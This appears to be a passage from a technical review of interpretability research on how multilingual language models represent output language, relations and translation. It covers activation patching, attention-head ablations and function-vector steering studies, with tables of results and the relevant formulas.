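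| Language and relation | "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París" or "French" |

When both prompts were in English, patching the final token in the middle layers often produced "Berlin", the answer given by applying the source prompt's relation to the target prompt's subject. Patching it in later layers produced "Paris", the source prompt's own answer. The final token therefore encodes the relation before it encodes the object.

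The other two pairings show when the language arrives. The next table gives the share of prompt pairs in which a patch produced each kind of mixed answer. The Spanish examples represent all the facts tested.

| Model and target language | Same relation: "Berlin" / "París" | Same subject: "París" / "French" |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, Spanish | 34.2% / 5.0% | 41.7% / 2.8% |
| EuroLLM, Russian | 63.5% / 4.6% | 61.7% / 9.3% |
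| XGLM, Spanish | 26.0% / 0.7% | 18.0% / 3.7% |
| XGLM, Russian | 51.4% / 2.2% | 64.8% / 4.1% |
| mT5, Spanish | 21.5% / 0.5% | 0.8% / 7.6% |
| mT5, Russian | 36.1% / 1.1% | 6.3% / 8.9% |

The right-hand column compares relation and language. "París" answers the source prompt's question in the target prompt's language, and in the decoder-only models it was much more common than "French". It appeared with patches in the middle layers, where the final token already determined the relation but the target prompt could still determine the language. In somewhat later layers, just before the model retrieves the object, the patched state also determined the language, and the model gave the English word "Berlin" for the Spanish sentence about Germany.

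The probability of the target prompt's normal answer fits this order. When the two prompts shared a relation, patches in the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM hardly reduced this probability, and for some languages they raised it. When the relations differed, the probability fell early for most languages. Evidently, the models can use a state for "capital of" from an English prompt to complete a Spanish sentence about a capital.

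The order is less clear for some languages. EuroLLM's training data didn't include Vietnamese. In tests with that language, 3.9% of about 100 pairs produced "París"-type answers and 8.0% produced "French"-type answers. Even in the clearest cases, many pairs produced no mixed answer.

As in the toy model, later layers may be replacing language information that the final token already holds. "The relation arrives first" therefore means that the model stops replacing the relation at an earlier layer than it stops replacing the language.

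Because every source prompt was in English, an English answer is also ambiguous. The patched state may specify English, or it may just lack Spanish, in which case the model falls back on English, as in *Steering the Language Axis*. In both cases the relation arrives before the language, since later layers no longer restore Spanish. Patching from a Russian prompt into a Spanish one would show whether the state can specify a language other than English.

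In mT5, the relation reached the final token at layers 15 to 21 and the language at layers 15 to 19. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the two arrive at about the same time, but leave open whether mT5 represents them separately. They suggest that a decoder-only model reads each item when the earlier tokens' states express it best, whereas mT5's decoder can use the same finished encoder states at every layer, so reading them in stages would have no advantage. They haven't tested this. The pattern in mT5's few mixed answers is also reversed, with "French"-type answers outnumbering "París"-type answers in all ten languages. That could mean that the language arrives slightly before the relation, or it could be the fallback to English again.

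### The same order of question and answer in 18 models

The step from relation to object follows a more general pattern. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) built 15 datasets in which each prompt combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as "What is the city of the story?" In 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, they patched the final token between prompts with different contexts and different requests.

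In Pythia 2.8B, patches before layer 13 left the answer unchanged. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the source prompt's question about the target prompt's story, with its usual accuracy. For example, if the source prompt asked for the city and the target prompt asked for the main character, the model named the city in the target prompt's story. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. Patches after layer 27 made the model give the source prompt's own answer.

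They found it in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they tested. They counted a combination if the mixed answer reached at least 70% of the correct answer's normal probability, and included only combinations in which the model's normal accuracy was above 70%. The main exception was a task in which large models had to copy an abstract pattern.

Request-patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state doesn't depend on one layout. In Pythia 2.8B, the late components behaved similarly in the patched run and on an ordinary prompt that combined the same story and question, with a relative difference of less than 12%. The patch therefore seems to engage the usual retrieval mechanism, at least in that model.

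The datasets include factual questions, such as which continent Muhammad Ali lived on. They also include translation, but the model only has to supply a surname in a French passage, and the surname is the same in English. These experiments therefore support the order in which the relation and the object arrive, but they don't show when the output language arrives.

### Does the model retrieve an object or a word?

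Fierro and colleagues call the retrieval of the object "extraction" and describe it as language-specific. To locate it, they applied the logit lens to what each attention and MLP component added at the final token. They counted an extraction when the top token matched the model's eventual answer.

The English state that produced "Berlin" in a Spanish sentence worked on a subject written in Spanish, so they argue that the models must represent subjects and relations in a largely shared form across languages. They also argue that information about the output language reached the final token before the model began extracting the object. If the model extracted the object first and got the language afterwards, patches between these prompts should sometimes have produced "París". Answers of that type made up at most 6.9% of pairs in EuroLLM and 8.7% in XGLM.

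This is good evidence that the state represents the output language before extraction, but not that extraction itself yields a word in that language. The model could instead retrieve a language-neutral concept, BERLIN, and then use the language already in the state to choose the word. Dumas and colleagues propose this kind of conversion for translation, and it would produce the same mixed answers.

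One of Fierro and colleagues' results suggests a conversion step. In English, attention did most of the extraction in the decoder-only models, but in most other languages the MLPs did it, without attention producing the answer first. Attention may bring in a shared concept, which the MLPs then turn into a Spanish or Russian word. However, the extraction measure detects only the final word, so it would not detect a shared concept.

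### Comparing the order with word translation

Fierro and colleagues contrast their result with that of Dumas and colleagues, who found that the output language comes first. But the two studies don't order the same pair:

```
word translation:   (operation not varied)      language → concept
fact recall:        relation       →       language → object
```

Where the two studies overlap, their results agree that the language comes before the concept to be expressed. All of these results in decoder-only models would fit a single sequence in which the operation comes first, then the language, then the concept.

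Neither study tested whether translation also has a stage at which the final token represents the operation without a language. Translation may differ because the output language is part of the task. A model can represent "capital of" without choosing a language, but "translate" is incomplete without one, so the model may retrieve the operation and the language together.

The tasks also differ in where the prompt shows the output language. In fact recall, every word of the sentence is in that language, so later layers can restore it from many places. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama 2 didn't restore Chinese even though its translation prompt still contained Chinese answers. A direct test would state the fact in English and ask for the answer in Spanish, but neither study did this.

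The experiments also used different numbers of demonstrations, five in translation and none in fact recall, and the effect of this difference hasn't been tested. Differences between models have been only partly tested. The order was the same in all five models in the translation experiment and in both decoder-only models in fact recall, so it probably isn't peculiar to one model. But no model was used in both experiments. The different result in mT5 can't be attributed to architecture alone, because mT5 also had a different training task and prompt format.

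More recent evidence shows that the order can vary within translation. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B translate whole sentences after five demonstrations. They patched the final token from a translation direction that the model handled well into one that it handled poorly. The source prompt contained either the same sentence or a different one. If both kinds of patch worked equally well, they must have transferred something other than the sentence's content.

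In Gemma, patches from into-English prompts switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16, whichever sentence they came from. Patches from the same sentence worked better only from layer 17 on. The gap was also one layer in the other two models, with English at layer 18 and content at layer 19 in Qwen, and English at layer 13 and content at layer 14 in Llama. Dumas and colleagues also found that language comes before concept.

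But switches between closely related languages appeared only at layer 24 in Gemma and Llama and layer 28 in Qwen, well after the content. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models default to English at first and settle on the specific target language late. If so, the type of task can't fully explain when the models settle on a language, because the task here was always translation.

The evidence for the late stage is weak, though. In Gemma, patching changed at most 12% of outputs from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The patch affected only the last prompt token, while the output was a whole sentence, so the model could read the original language label again for every later word. Dumas and colleagues measured only the first token of a one-word answer, which made an early choice of language easier to detect. Calling the early stage a "default" is also debatable,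 since the source prompts explicitly asked for English.

### Where recall fails in other languages

Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the models recalled correctly. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also examined failures. It tested Llama 3.2 3B on ten relations in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model completed 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly.

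Under the logit lens, the English answer rose from about layer 10 and was often the top token by layer 21. The answer in the prompt's language overtook it only in the last layers. Lu and colleagues infer that the model retrieves the fact through an English-centred mechanism and then converts the answer into the prompt's language. They classify 21.7% of the errors as failures of conversion, because the correct English answer was the top token at layer 21. They classify the other 78.3% as failures of recall, because it wasn't the top token there.

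Their counts suggest that English isn't always an intermediate step. Of the 508 correct final answers, 123, or about a quarter, came without the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21. The late appearance of the Spanish word doesn't contradict the order Fierro and colleagues reported, because a state can specify Spanish before it favours any Spanish word.

Lu and colleagues built one vector for each kind of failure. For conversion failures, they built a translation vector by subtracting the average final-token state on fact prompts from the average on prompts that explicitly asked for a translation of the answer. The model could translate 56.1% of the answers when asked, so it often had the necessary vocabulary. For recall failures, they built a recall vector by averaging final-token states over five-shot fact prompts from all relations and languages. They added the recall vector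 at layer 3. They added the translation vector at layer 21 when they used it alone and at layer 25 when they used both. The table gives accuracy on held-out facts.

| Prompt language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
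| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

The translation vector also raised the share of correct English intermediate answers that led to a correct final answer, from 39.6% to 67.7% on average. In Chinese, this share had been zero.

These gains show that the model had stored many facts it failed to produce, but they don't show why. The recall vector averages over all ten relations, so it can't specify which one to use. It also improved English by 11 percentage points, so the fault it corrects isn't specifically multilingual. In all of its source prompts, a short factual answer comes next, and the vector may mainly supply this format.

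The translation vector has a similar problem. Its translation prompts end in "Translation:", where a single word should follow, while the fact prompts stop in the middle of a sentence. Lu and colleagues expected the answer as the next token, so they would mark a model wrong if it first wrote an article or another filler word. Fierro and colleagues had avoided this by adding such words to the prompt.

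An ablation gives better evidence that the languages share a retrieval mechanism. Lu and colleagues removed the five attention heads that mattered most for each relation in English. Accuracy fell sharply on the non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly, but changed little on those it had answered incorrectly. The model therefore seems to use the same heads in several languages when it recalls a fact successfully. Ordinary five-shot prompts still gave higher accuracy than the two vectors combined.

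## Translating sentences: separate heads for language and for meaning

Most of the translation experiments so far used single words and patched a token's whole state, which shows when the output language appears in the state but not which components put it there. Todd and colleagues searched for individual heads, but their method would have missed any that carried only the output language. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) used whole sentences and added a corrupted prompt that removes the output language but keeps the translations correct.

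### Two corrupted prompts

They split translation into two subtasks: identifying the target language, and writing a sentence equivalent to the source. Their prompts mark each source sentence with "Q:" and each translation with "A:", without any instruction or language label, so the model has to infer both subtasks from the demonstrations. With two of the five demonstrations and arrows in place of the markers, a clean prompt and its two corrupted versions could look like this:

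```
clean:              I am hungry. → J'ai faim.
                    The door is open. → La porte est ouverte.
                    It is cold. →

mixed languages:    I am hungry. → Tengo hambre.
                    The door is open. → Дверь открыта.
                    It is cold. →

unrelated answers:  I am hungry. → Le train part à midi.
                    The door is open. → Elle aime la musique.
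                    It is cold. →
```

In the mixed-language prompt, every answer correctly translates its source into one of various languages other than French. The prompt still demonstrates translation but no longer indicates French. If anything, it is evidence against French, the one likely language that never appears. In the unrelated-answer prompt, every answer is a French sentence unrelated to its source, so the model can still tell that it should write French but not that it should translate.

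All three prompts have the same query, so the concept to be expressed never changes. The unrelated answers remove the instruction to preserve the source's meaning, so "sentence equivalence" refers to that instruction rather than to the meaning of any particular sentence.

### Choosing the token and scoring the heads

When the answer is one word, the experimenter can measure the probability of its first token. A sentence has many tokens, and the two prompts may lead to different predictions at only some of them. After "Il fait", for example, the partial answer already indicates that the output language is French.

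Lasnier and colleagues therefore fed the model the reference translation y token by token and compared its predictions after the clean prompt with those after the corrupted one. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions P and Q are identical:

```
D_KL(P || Q) = Σ P(token) log [ P(token) / Q(token) ]

i* = the position i at which
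     D_KL( P(· | clean, y_<i) || P(· | corrupted, y_<i) ) is largest
```

Here y_<i is the part of the reference translation before position i. The next table gives invented probabilities for the mixed-language prompt and the reference "Il fait froid". It groups all tokens except the reference token into one alternative to keep the arithmetic short.

| Answer so far | Next reference token | Probability, clean prompt | Probability, corrupted prompt | KL divergence |
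|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | "Il" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| "Il" | "fait" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| "Il fait" | "froid" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The procedure would choose "Il". The experimenter then runs the corrupted prompt, followed by any reference tokens before i*, and replaces one head's output with its average over clean prompts. The head's score is the change in the log-probability of the chosen token:

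```
Δ(head) = log P(y_i* | corrupted, head patched) - log P(y_i* | corrupted)
```

If patching a head raises the probability of "Il" from 0.20 to 0.30, its score is log(1.5), or about 0.41. Heads with high scores on mixed-language prompts are language heads, and those with high scores on unrelated-answer prompts are translation heads. Because the experimenter patches in an average over many sentences, a head can't score well by carrying the content of a single sentence.

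The choice of token had a limited effect. In Gemma 3 4B, testing the first token of the answer identified the same top two language heads, in layers 17 and 24, and mostly the same top translation heads. In the 12-billion-parameter model, steering with the resulting heads worked about equally well however the token was chosen, but smaller models were more sensitive to the choice.

### A few heads in each group

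The main experiments used base models, which had no training in following instructions. These were five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion parameters), three of Qwen3 (0.6 to 4 billion), Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Llama 2 7B. The sentences came from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in more than 200 languages. Lasnier and colleagues tested translation from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof, and from each of these into English, 20 directions in all. They used 997 sentences to find the heads and another 1,012 to evaluate the translations. The most complete results are for Gemma 3 12B.

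In each translation direction, only 5 to 10 heads scored clearly higher than the rest, and they were mostly the same heads in all 20 directions. One demonstration was enough to find them. Without demonstrations, all the scores were low, as expected, because the clean prompt then gives no indication of the task.

The two groups were mostly separate. The top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) of 0.13, which means that about 23% of the heads in each group were also in the other. Two random groups of this size would share about 5%, for an index of 0.03, so a head that matters for the language is more likely than chance to matter for the operation too. Across the other models and directions, the index was typically below 0.2.

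### Adding both kinds of output

To test whether these heads are enough to produce translations, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a bare source sentence between "Q:" and "A:" and added the average clean outputs of the chosen heads to the residual stream. They call the outputs of language heads language vectors and those of translation heads equivalence vectors. They added each vector at its head's own layer, without rescaling it. This avoids two of the problems with the function vectors that Shih and colleagues examined, which were enlarged and added before the point where the heads normally write their outputs.

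With about 1% of each kind of head steered, Gemma 3 12B translated at least as well as it did when a prompt named the task and both languages. Translation out of English averaged 34.9 BLEU. Lasnier and colleagues compare this with 37.5 for ordinary prompts with five demonstrations, but that average also includes translation into English, so the 2.6-point difference doesn't measure how much quality steering loses. Matching an instruction is also a fairly weak test for base models. The smallest Gemma model did much better with steering than with the instruction, mainly because it could hardly follow the instruction.

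Adding only one kind of vector gave poor translations overall. In five examples of translation into French, the equivalence vectors alone preserved the meaning each time, but two outputs were in Chinese, one was in Spanish and only two were in French. With the language vectors alone, the output was always in French, but in two cases it was just "Vrai" ("True"), as if the source sentence had been a statement to judge. The other three outputs were good translations.

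These examples were chosen to illustrate the failures, so the proportions mean little, but they help clarify what the vectors contain. With the equivalence vectors, the model changed the language even though nothing specified which one to use. This suggests that the vectors encode something closer to "translate" than to "preserve the meaning", since copying the English sentence would also preserve its meaning. The successes with language vectors alone suggest that the model often translates by default when it has an English sentence and has to answer in French.

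Scaling the vectors up or down also worked, within limits. In tests on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the best multipliers were between 0.5 and 3, and they were higher when fewer heads were used. Negative multipliers were extremely disruptive. As in some of Todd and colleagues' tests, the vectors were present at every generated token, so the results don't show whether adding them once would keep a whole sentence in French.

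### Removing heads in each direction

For the ablation experiments, Lasnier and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero and used the prompt that names the task and languages. This also tests whether heads found with demonstrations matter when an instruction supplies the same information. Removing 1% of either kind was enough to make translation substantially worse, but the effects depended on the direction:

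| Direction | Language heads removed | Translation heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Out of English | Sharp drop in quality; the model can't stay in the target language | Gradual decline; the model often repeats the source or translates badly |
| Into English | Gradual decline; the output stays in English | Sharp drop in quality; the output stays in English |

In one example, the model translated a sentence about carbon emissions from English without its language heads. The output began in French, switched to Spanish for "carbon dioxide" and then copied the rest of the English source. With the translation heads missing instead, the model turned a two-sentence passage about the scientific method into a single French sentence saying that science aims to understand the world.

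Lasnier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to training data dominated by English. The model writes English by default, so it needs the language heads mainly for other languages. Their patching results fit this explanation, since language heads scored lower when the target language was English. The finding in *Steering the Language Axis* that output reverts to English when another language's vector is ablated also fits.

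The default explains why language heads matter less for translation into English, but not why translation heads matter more. One possible but untested reason is that having to answer an English sentence in French already implies translation, as the examples with language vectors alone suggest. Having to answer a French sentence in English doesn't, because the model might equally well comment on the sentence or continue it.

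Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage, so the effect isn't simply due to having fewer heads. But most heads matter little for any task, so random heads are a weak control. A stricter control would remove heads that are equally important for something other than translation.

### Equivalence vectors from other directions

If the two kinds of head separate the operation from the language, an equivalence vector from one translation direction should work in another. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by combining language vectors from each direction with equivalence vectors from every other direction. For example, a model given language vectors from English-to-French prompts and equivalence vectors from Chinese-to-English prompts should still translate into French. Translation quality stayed about the same whichever direction supplied the equivalence vectors, except in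 combinations that involved Wolof.

The heads' output vectors show a similar pattern. For the top head of each kind in Gemma 3 12B, the paper uses cosine similarity to compare the head's average output between translation directions. The baseline is the same head's average output over 1,000 passages of ordinary web text.

| Comparison | Equivalence vectors | Language vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with the same target language | around 0.9 | highest values |
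| Directions with different target languages | generally 0.7 to 0.9 | near the baseline, with a few exceptions |
| A direction and ordinary text | near 0 | used as the baseline |

The exceptions among the language vectors were pairs that share a script or are closely related, such as Japanese and Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, and Spanish and French. The same head therefore writes different vectors for different target languages, so a few heads can serve all of them.

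The similarity between equivalence vectors was also around 0.9 for directions with the same source language. The experiments included only translation into or out of English, not directions such as French to Chinese, so two directions could share a source or a target only if both went into English or both went out of it. The lower similarities must therefore come mainly from comparing directions into English with directions out of it. An equivalence vector may still contain some information about whether the source or the answer is in English, although this made little difference to the translations.

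Applying the logit lens to the top heads' vectors gives another indication of the difference. In Gemma 3 4B, the top tokens for the French language vector included "French", "Québec" and "à", and those for the Portuguese one included "Brazilian", "Portuguese" and "São". For Swahili, they were mostly places and peoples, including "Tanzania" and "Kenyan", so the vector may carry associations with East Africa as well as the language. The equivalence vectors gave an incoherent mixture of tokens in different scripts. In the 12-billion-parameter model, words such as "Planting" and "Vegetation" appeared near the top in all five directions examined.

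The readings for the 270-million-parameter model were mostly noise, and in the 12-billion-parameter model the Swahili vector gave a mixture that included Indonesian, Japanese and Polish words. The clear readings also raise the possibility that language vectors work partly by directly increasing the scores of words in the target language. Todd and colleagues found no sign of this in their translation vectors, but they selected heads in a way closer to the search for translation heads.

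Wolof gave the weakest results throughout. Its heads overlapped with those for other languages but had lower scores, and the similarities between its vectors and others were about 0.3 lower. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor Wolof, which reflects how little Wolof there is in the training data. This is plausible because patching can only restore what the clean run does better than the corrupted one, and there is little to restore if the model translates badly even after correct demonstrations. Similarly, the Qwen3 models write Swahili poorly, and almost no head stood out for it. These results therefore don't show that models use a different set of heads for rarer languages.

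### Heads from earlier studies of translation

*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) had already searched for heads that matter for translating single words in Llama 2 7B. It found them mainly in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Language pairs with a common source or target shared more than 60% of these heads, and the two directions of one pair, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese, shared more than 70%.

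That work treated the shared heads as part of a general translation mechanism. When Lasnier and colleagues scored the same model on English-to-Chinese translation, four of the earlier work's top five heads were language heads. That work had corrupted its prompts by changing the instruction or leaving out the target language, so its search would be expected to find such heads. By contrast, three of the top five heads that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found while studying wrong-language and repetition errors were translation heads.

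The layers of the reclassified heads can also be compared with the word experiments of Dumas and colleagues, which used the same model. The four language heads are in layers 12, 14, 16 and 30. The first three are within layers 12 to 16, where patching the final token changed the language but not the concept. The translation heads named in the comparison with earlier studies are in layers 9, 12, 12 and 15. This would fit the operation reaching the final token slightly before the language, or at about the same time. The evidence is thin because the comparison names only heads that those studies had also found.

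The most important head in *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, which is in the last layer, doesn't fit either group. It scored close to zero on both the mixed-language and the unrelated-answer prompts. A head this late might help produce a particular answer word, in which case averaging its output over many sentences would remove the effect.

### Heads that carry the sentence itself

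Translation heads supply an operation, so other heads must bring in the content of the source sentence. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, looked for these other heads by changing the source sentence and keeping the demonstrations the same. They compared the model's preference for a reference translation after it read the matching source sentence and after it read a different one, and measured how much each head contributed to the difference. They estimated these contributions from gradients to avoid a separate run for every head.

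They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B in all 56 translation directions among eight languages, including pairs without English, such as Turkish to Hebrew. The heads with the greatest influence on translation also strongly affected the models' ability to produce grammatical text in a single language. Heads that matter for translation may therefore have a more general function, possibly including those that Lasnier and colleagues call translation heads.

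Brinton and colleagues also examined whether translation quality depends on the particular pair of languages. They approximated the BLEU score for source language S and target language T as

```
BLEU(S, T) ≈ μ + α_S + β_T
```

where μ is the overall average and the other two terms depend on one language each. This accounted for 93% of the variance between directions in Llama and 88% in Aya, leaving little for anything specific to a pair. The result agrees with the successful transfer of equivalence vectors. It is only a correlation, however. A model with a separate routine for each pair could show the same pattern if each routine worked as well as the model's knowledge of the two languages allowed.

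In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) selected heads by where they attend. The model read a passage in one language, usually English, and answered in another. A head scored highly if it attended most to the word in the passage that corresponded to the word the model was writing. In Qwen2.5 7B, the top heads were mostly in layers 14 to 23, and their rankings were similar across five answer languages. Masking 25 of them in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by an average of 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 points for masking heads that copy words within one language. These tasks required no translation, which again suggests that heads found in a cross-language setting also have other uses.

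### The same heads for several languages in ordinary text

All of these experiments used translation or questions about a passage. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, also scored heads on running text, with no translation task. They used the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained mainly on English and French. They split 1,000 English passages into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

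For French, the clean run had a French context and the corrupted run had the same context in English. The researchers replaced each head's output in the corrupted run with its average output across the clean runs, then measured the change in the log-probability of the first token of the French continuation. This scoring method is nearly the same as in the translation experiments, but here the clean and corrupted runs differ in the language of the preceding text.

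A small number of heads stood out, mostly in later layers, and they were largely the same for all four languages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the top ten heads for different languages had five to eight heads in common (Jaccard indices of 0.33 to 0.67). For random groups of heads, the index would be below 0.01. French had the lowest overlap with the other languages at all three model sizes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data led the models to develop some heads specifically for it.

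This extends the finding of shared language heads to another model family and kind of prompt. But with running text, the heads may detect the language of the context, choose the language of the output, or both. All four languages also use the Latin alphabet, while the translation experiments included Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Russian.

### Ablation studies that report language-specific heads

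Other studies report heads that matter for only one language. In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) switched off the heads in the late layers of Aya 23 8B one at a time. The model then answered 500 questions about English passages and the same 500 in Hindi, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the answers. Naufil sorted the heads into those that affected only English, only Hindi, both or neither.

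The categories are hard to trust. The list of heads that affected neither language contains only 12 of the several hundred tested, which suggests that very small changes in accuracy counted as effects. The study used no significance tests, and switching off some heads corrected mistakes. Also, the test measures whether the answer is right, so a head that affects only Hindi could be needed for understanding Hindi rather than for selecting it as the output language.

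Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, provide stronger evidence. For each language, they estimated how much switching off each head in Aya 23 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B would worsen the prediction of Wikipedia text. They then removed the top 2% of heads for that language, except those that ranked highly for every language. In Aya, removing the Chinese heads raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Chinese text from 8.7 to 14.1, while removing random heads raised it to 8.9. For almost every language, removing its own heads did more damage than removing those of another language.

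They also found heads that mattered for all the languages tested, about 1% of all heads in Aya and 5% in Llama. Removing these heads lowered the average quality score of summaries from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, while removing random heads made little difference.

The language-specific heads don't necessarily contradict the shared ones, because the studies select heads by different contrasts:

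| Study | What changes between runs | What a high-scoring head may carry |
|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues, mixed languages | The languages of the demonstrated answers | The output language |
| Lasnier and colleagues, unrelated answers | Whether the answers translate their sources | The operation |
| Brinton and colleagues | The source sentence | The content to be translated |
| Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues | The language of the preceding text | The language just read or about to be written |
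| Liu and colleagues | Whether the head is active | Anything needed to predict text in that language |

The last contrast is the broadest, because a head that helps the model put together the pieces of Korean words would count as a Korean head even if it had no influence on the choice of output language. Many of the heads Liu and colleagues found are in the lower layers, where such processing is likely, while the language heads in translation are mostly in higher layers.

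One of their experiments does concern the choice of language. Mistral 7B often summarized non-English articles in English. Only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese, and 67% of its summaries of Spanish articles were in Spanish. After they switched off the 5% of heads most important for English text, both figures rose to 100%, on 100 articles each. This suggests that, at least in Mistral, some heads push the output towards English, and that English isn't only a default for when no head specifies a language.

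The ablation and patching studies both found that some heads serve several languages. Apart from Naufil's work, they also found that a small share of the heads has most of the effect. None of them compared the two kinds of language head in one model, so it is unclear how many of the heads that are specific to a language when the model processes ordinary text also help select that language for a translation.

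## Whether a translation vector specifies its target language

Lasnier and colleagues searched separately for the two parts of the translation task, which gave them a language vector and an equivalence vector. The original function-vector method uses a single search, and its English-to-French vector is the sum of the chosen heads' outputs. That vector made GPT-J answer in French, so it seems to contain the output language. But Todd and colleagues also report that English-to-French accuracy with the vector stayed low in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, though it was higher than with the bare prompt. The test would have counted a good translation into the wrong language as an error, so part of the low accuracy could come from a vector that encodes "translate" better than "French".

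### One vector and ten languages

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested this possibility by looking for correct translations in languages that the vector's source prompts never contained. They extracted vectors for English to French, English to German and English to Spanish in three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from the company Cohere. They then added each vector to zero-shot prompts for 120 English words. Because states in the residual stream grow longer with depth, they scaled the vector v to the length of the state h it was added to:

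```
h_new = h + α |h| (v / |v|)
```

The prompts didn't name a target language. Each English word therefore gave one list of next-token probabilities without the vector and one with it, and Laiyk and colleagues looked up the correct translation in ten languages in both lists. Three of these were the extraction languages. The other seven were Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. For each language they computed

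```
rank gain = rank of the translation without the vector
            - rank of the translation with the vector
```

Averaged over the three vectors, the gain was positive for all ten languages, and adding the vector in the middle layers produced the largest gain. Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese gained the most places, although none of them had appeared in the extraction prompts. Their words had started much further down the list, so they could rise more places.

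The individual tokens that gained the most probability also came from several languages. For "wallet" in Gemma, the largest gains Laiyk and colleagues list are for the Chinese word (1.7 percentage points), Portuguese "carteira" (0.8 points) and the Japanese word (0.7 points). A vector that encoded only "answer in French", "answer in German" or "answer in Spanish" would not make these words more likely. For "password" in Llama, however, Spanish "contraseña" gained 21.4 points, while the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words gained half a point or less. Laiyk and colleagues don't state which vector produced which example. If this one came from the Spanish vector, it would be evidence that the vector favours its target language.

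### Why a gain in rank is not a translation

Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token can rise from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 and still be far from the top. A French token that rises from rank 40 to rank 2 gains only 38 places but comes close to being the answer. Average gains in rank are therefore weak evidence of what the model would write. They also can't show that it would translate correctly into ten languages, because the prompt is the same for every language and only one token can rank first.

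The scoring also uses only the first token of each translation. In Hindi or Arabic, this can be a single letter or a short fragment that begins many words. A vector that merely made Hindi text more likely would make such fragments more likely too, even if it carried no information about the word to be translated. Whole words such as "carteira" are better evidence, but some of the labelled examples are doubtful. For instance, the paper labels "parole", one of Gemma's top tokens for "password", as French, but in French it means "speech" or "word".

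The longer lists in the paper's appendix also contain many English words. In all eight examples for Gemma, the first token listed is English. In six of them it is the query itself, such as "spoon", "swimmer" or "deadline", and for "fridge" it is "refrigerator". So in Gemma the vector seems to specify only that the output should be a word for the concept, in any language including English, and not that it should be a translation.

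Perhaps almost any function vector would have this effect. After a bare prompt, a model may predict punctuation, an article or the start of a sentence. A vector taken from word-pair prompts shifts its predictions toward a single content word related to the query, and this alone could make the query's translations more likely. Laiyk and colleagues report no comparison with a vector for another task, such as antonyms, at the same strength. Shih and colleagues made that comparison for the past tense in Qwen2.5 and found that another task's vector worked at least as well.

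These results don't contradict GPT-J's French answers. A vector can raise translations in ten languages and still raise the French one most. One could detect such a preference by comparing how much the French vector raises French words with how much the German and Spanish vectors raise them. The main results average over all three vectors, which hides the difference. The appendix plots the vectors separately, but the paper doesn't discuss whether each language gains most from its own vector.

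### Shared heads can write different vectors

To explain the transfer between languages, Laiyk and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring heads for each translation direction. Eight of the ten were the same in every direction in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Todd and colleagues chose one set of heads per model by pooling all their tasks, so their method could not have shown this overlap.

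The overlap in heads is consistent with a shared translation signal but doesn't establish one, because the same heads could still produce French, German and Spanish function vectors with little in common. Lasnier and colleagues found that the same language head writes quite different vectors for different target languages. Comparing the three function vectors directly would be more informative.

Laiyk and colleagues also removed the vector's direction from the residual stream. With u as the vector scaled to length 1, the edited state is

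```
h_new = h - α (h · u) u
```

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along u. This lowered the rank of the correct translations, again in several languages and mainly after edits in the middle layers. Accuracy hardly changed on eleven benchmarks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning, and general knowledge in German, Spanish and French. Laiyk and colleagues report a largest change of one or two points, but their table includes a three-point drop for Gemma on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

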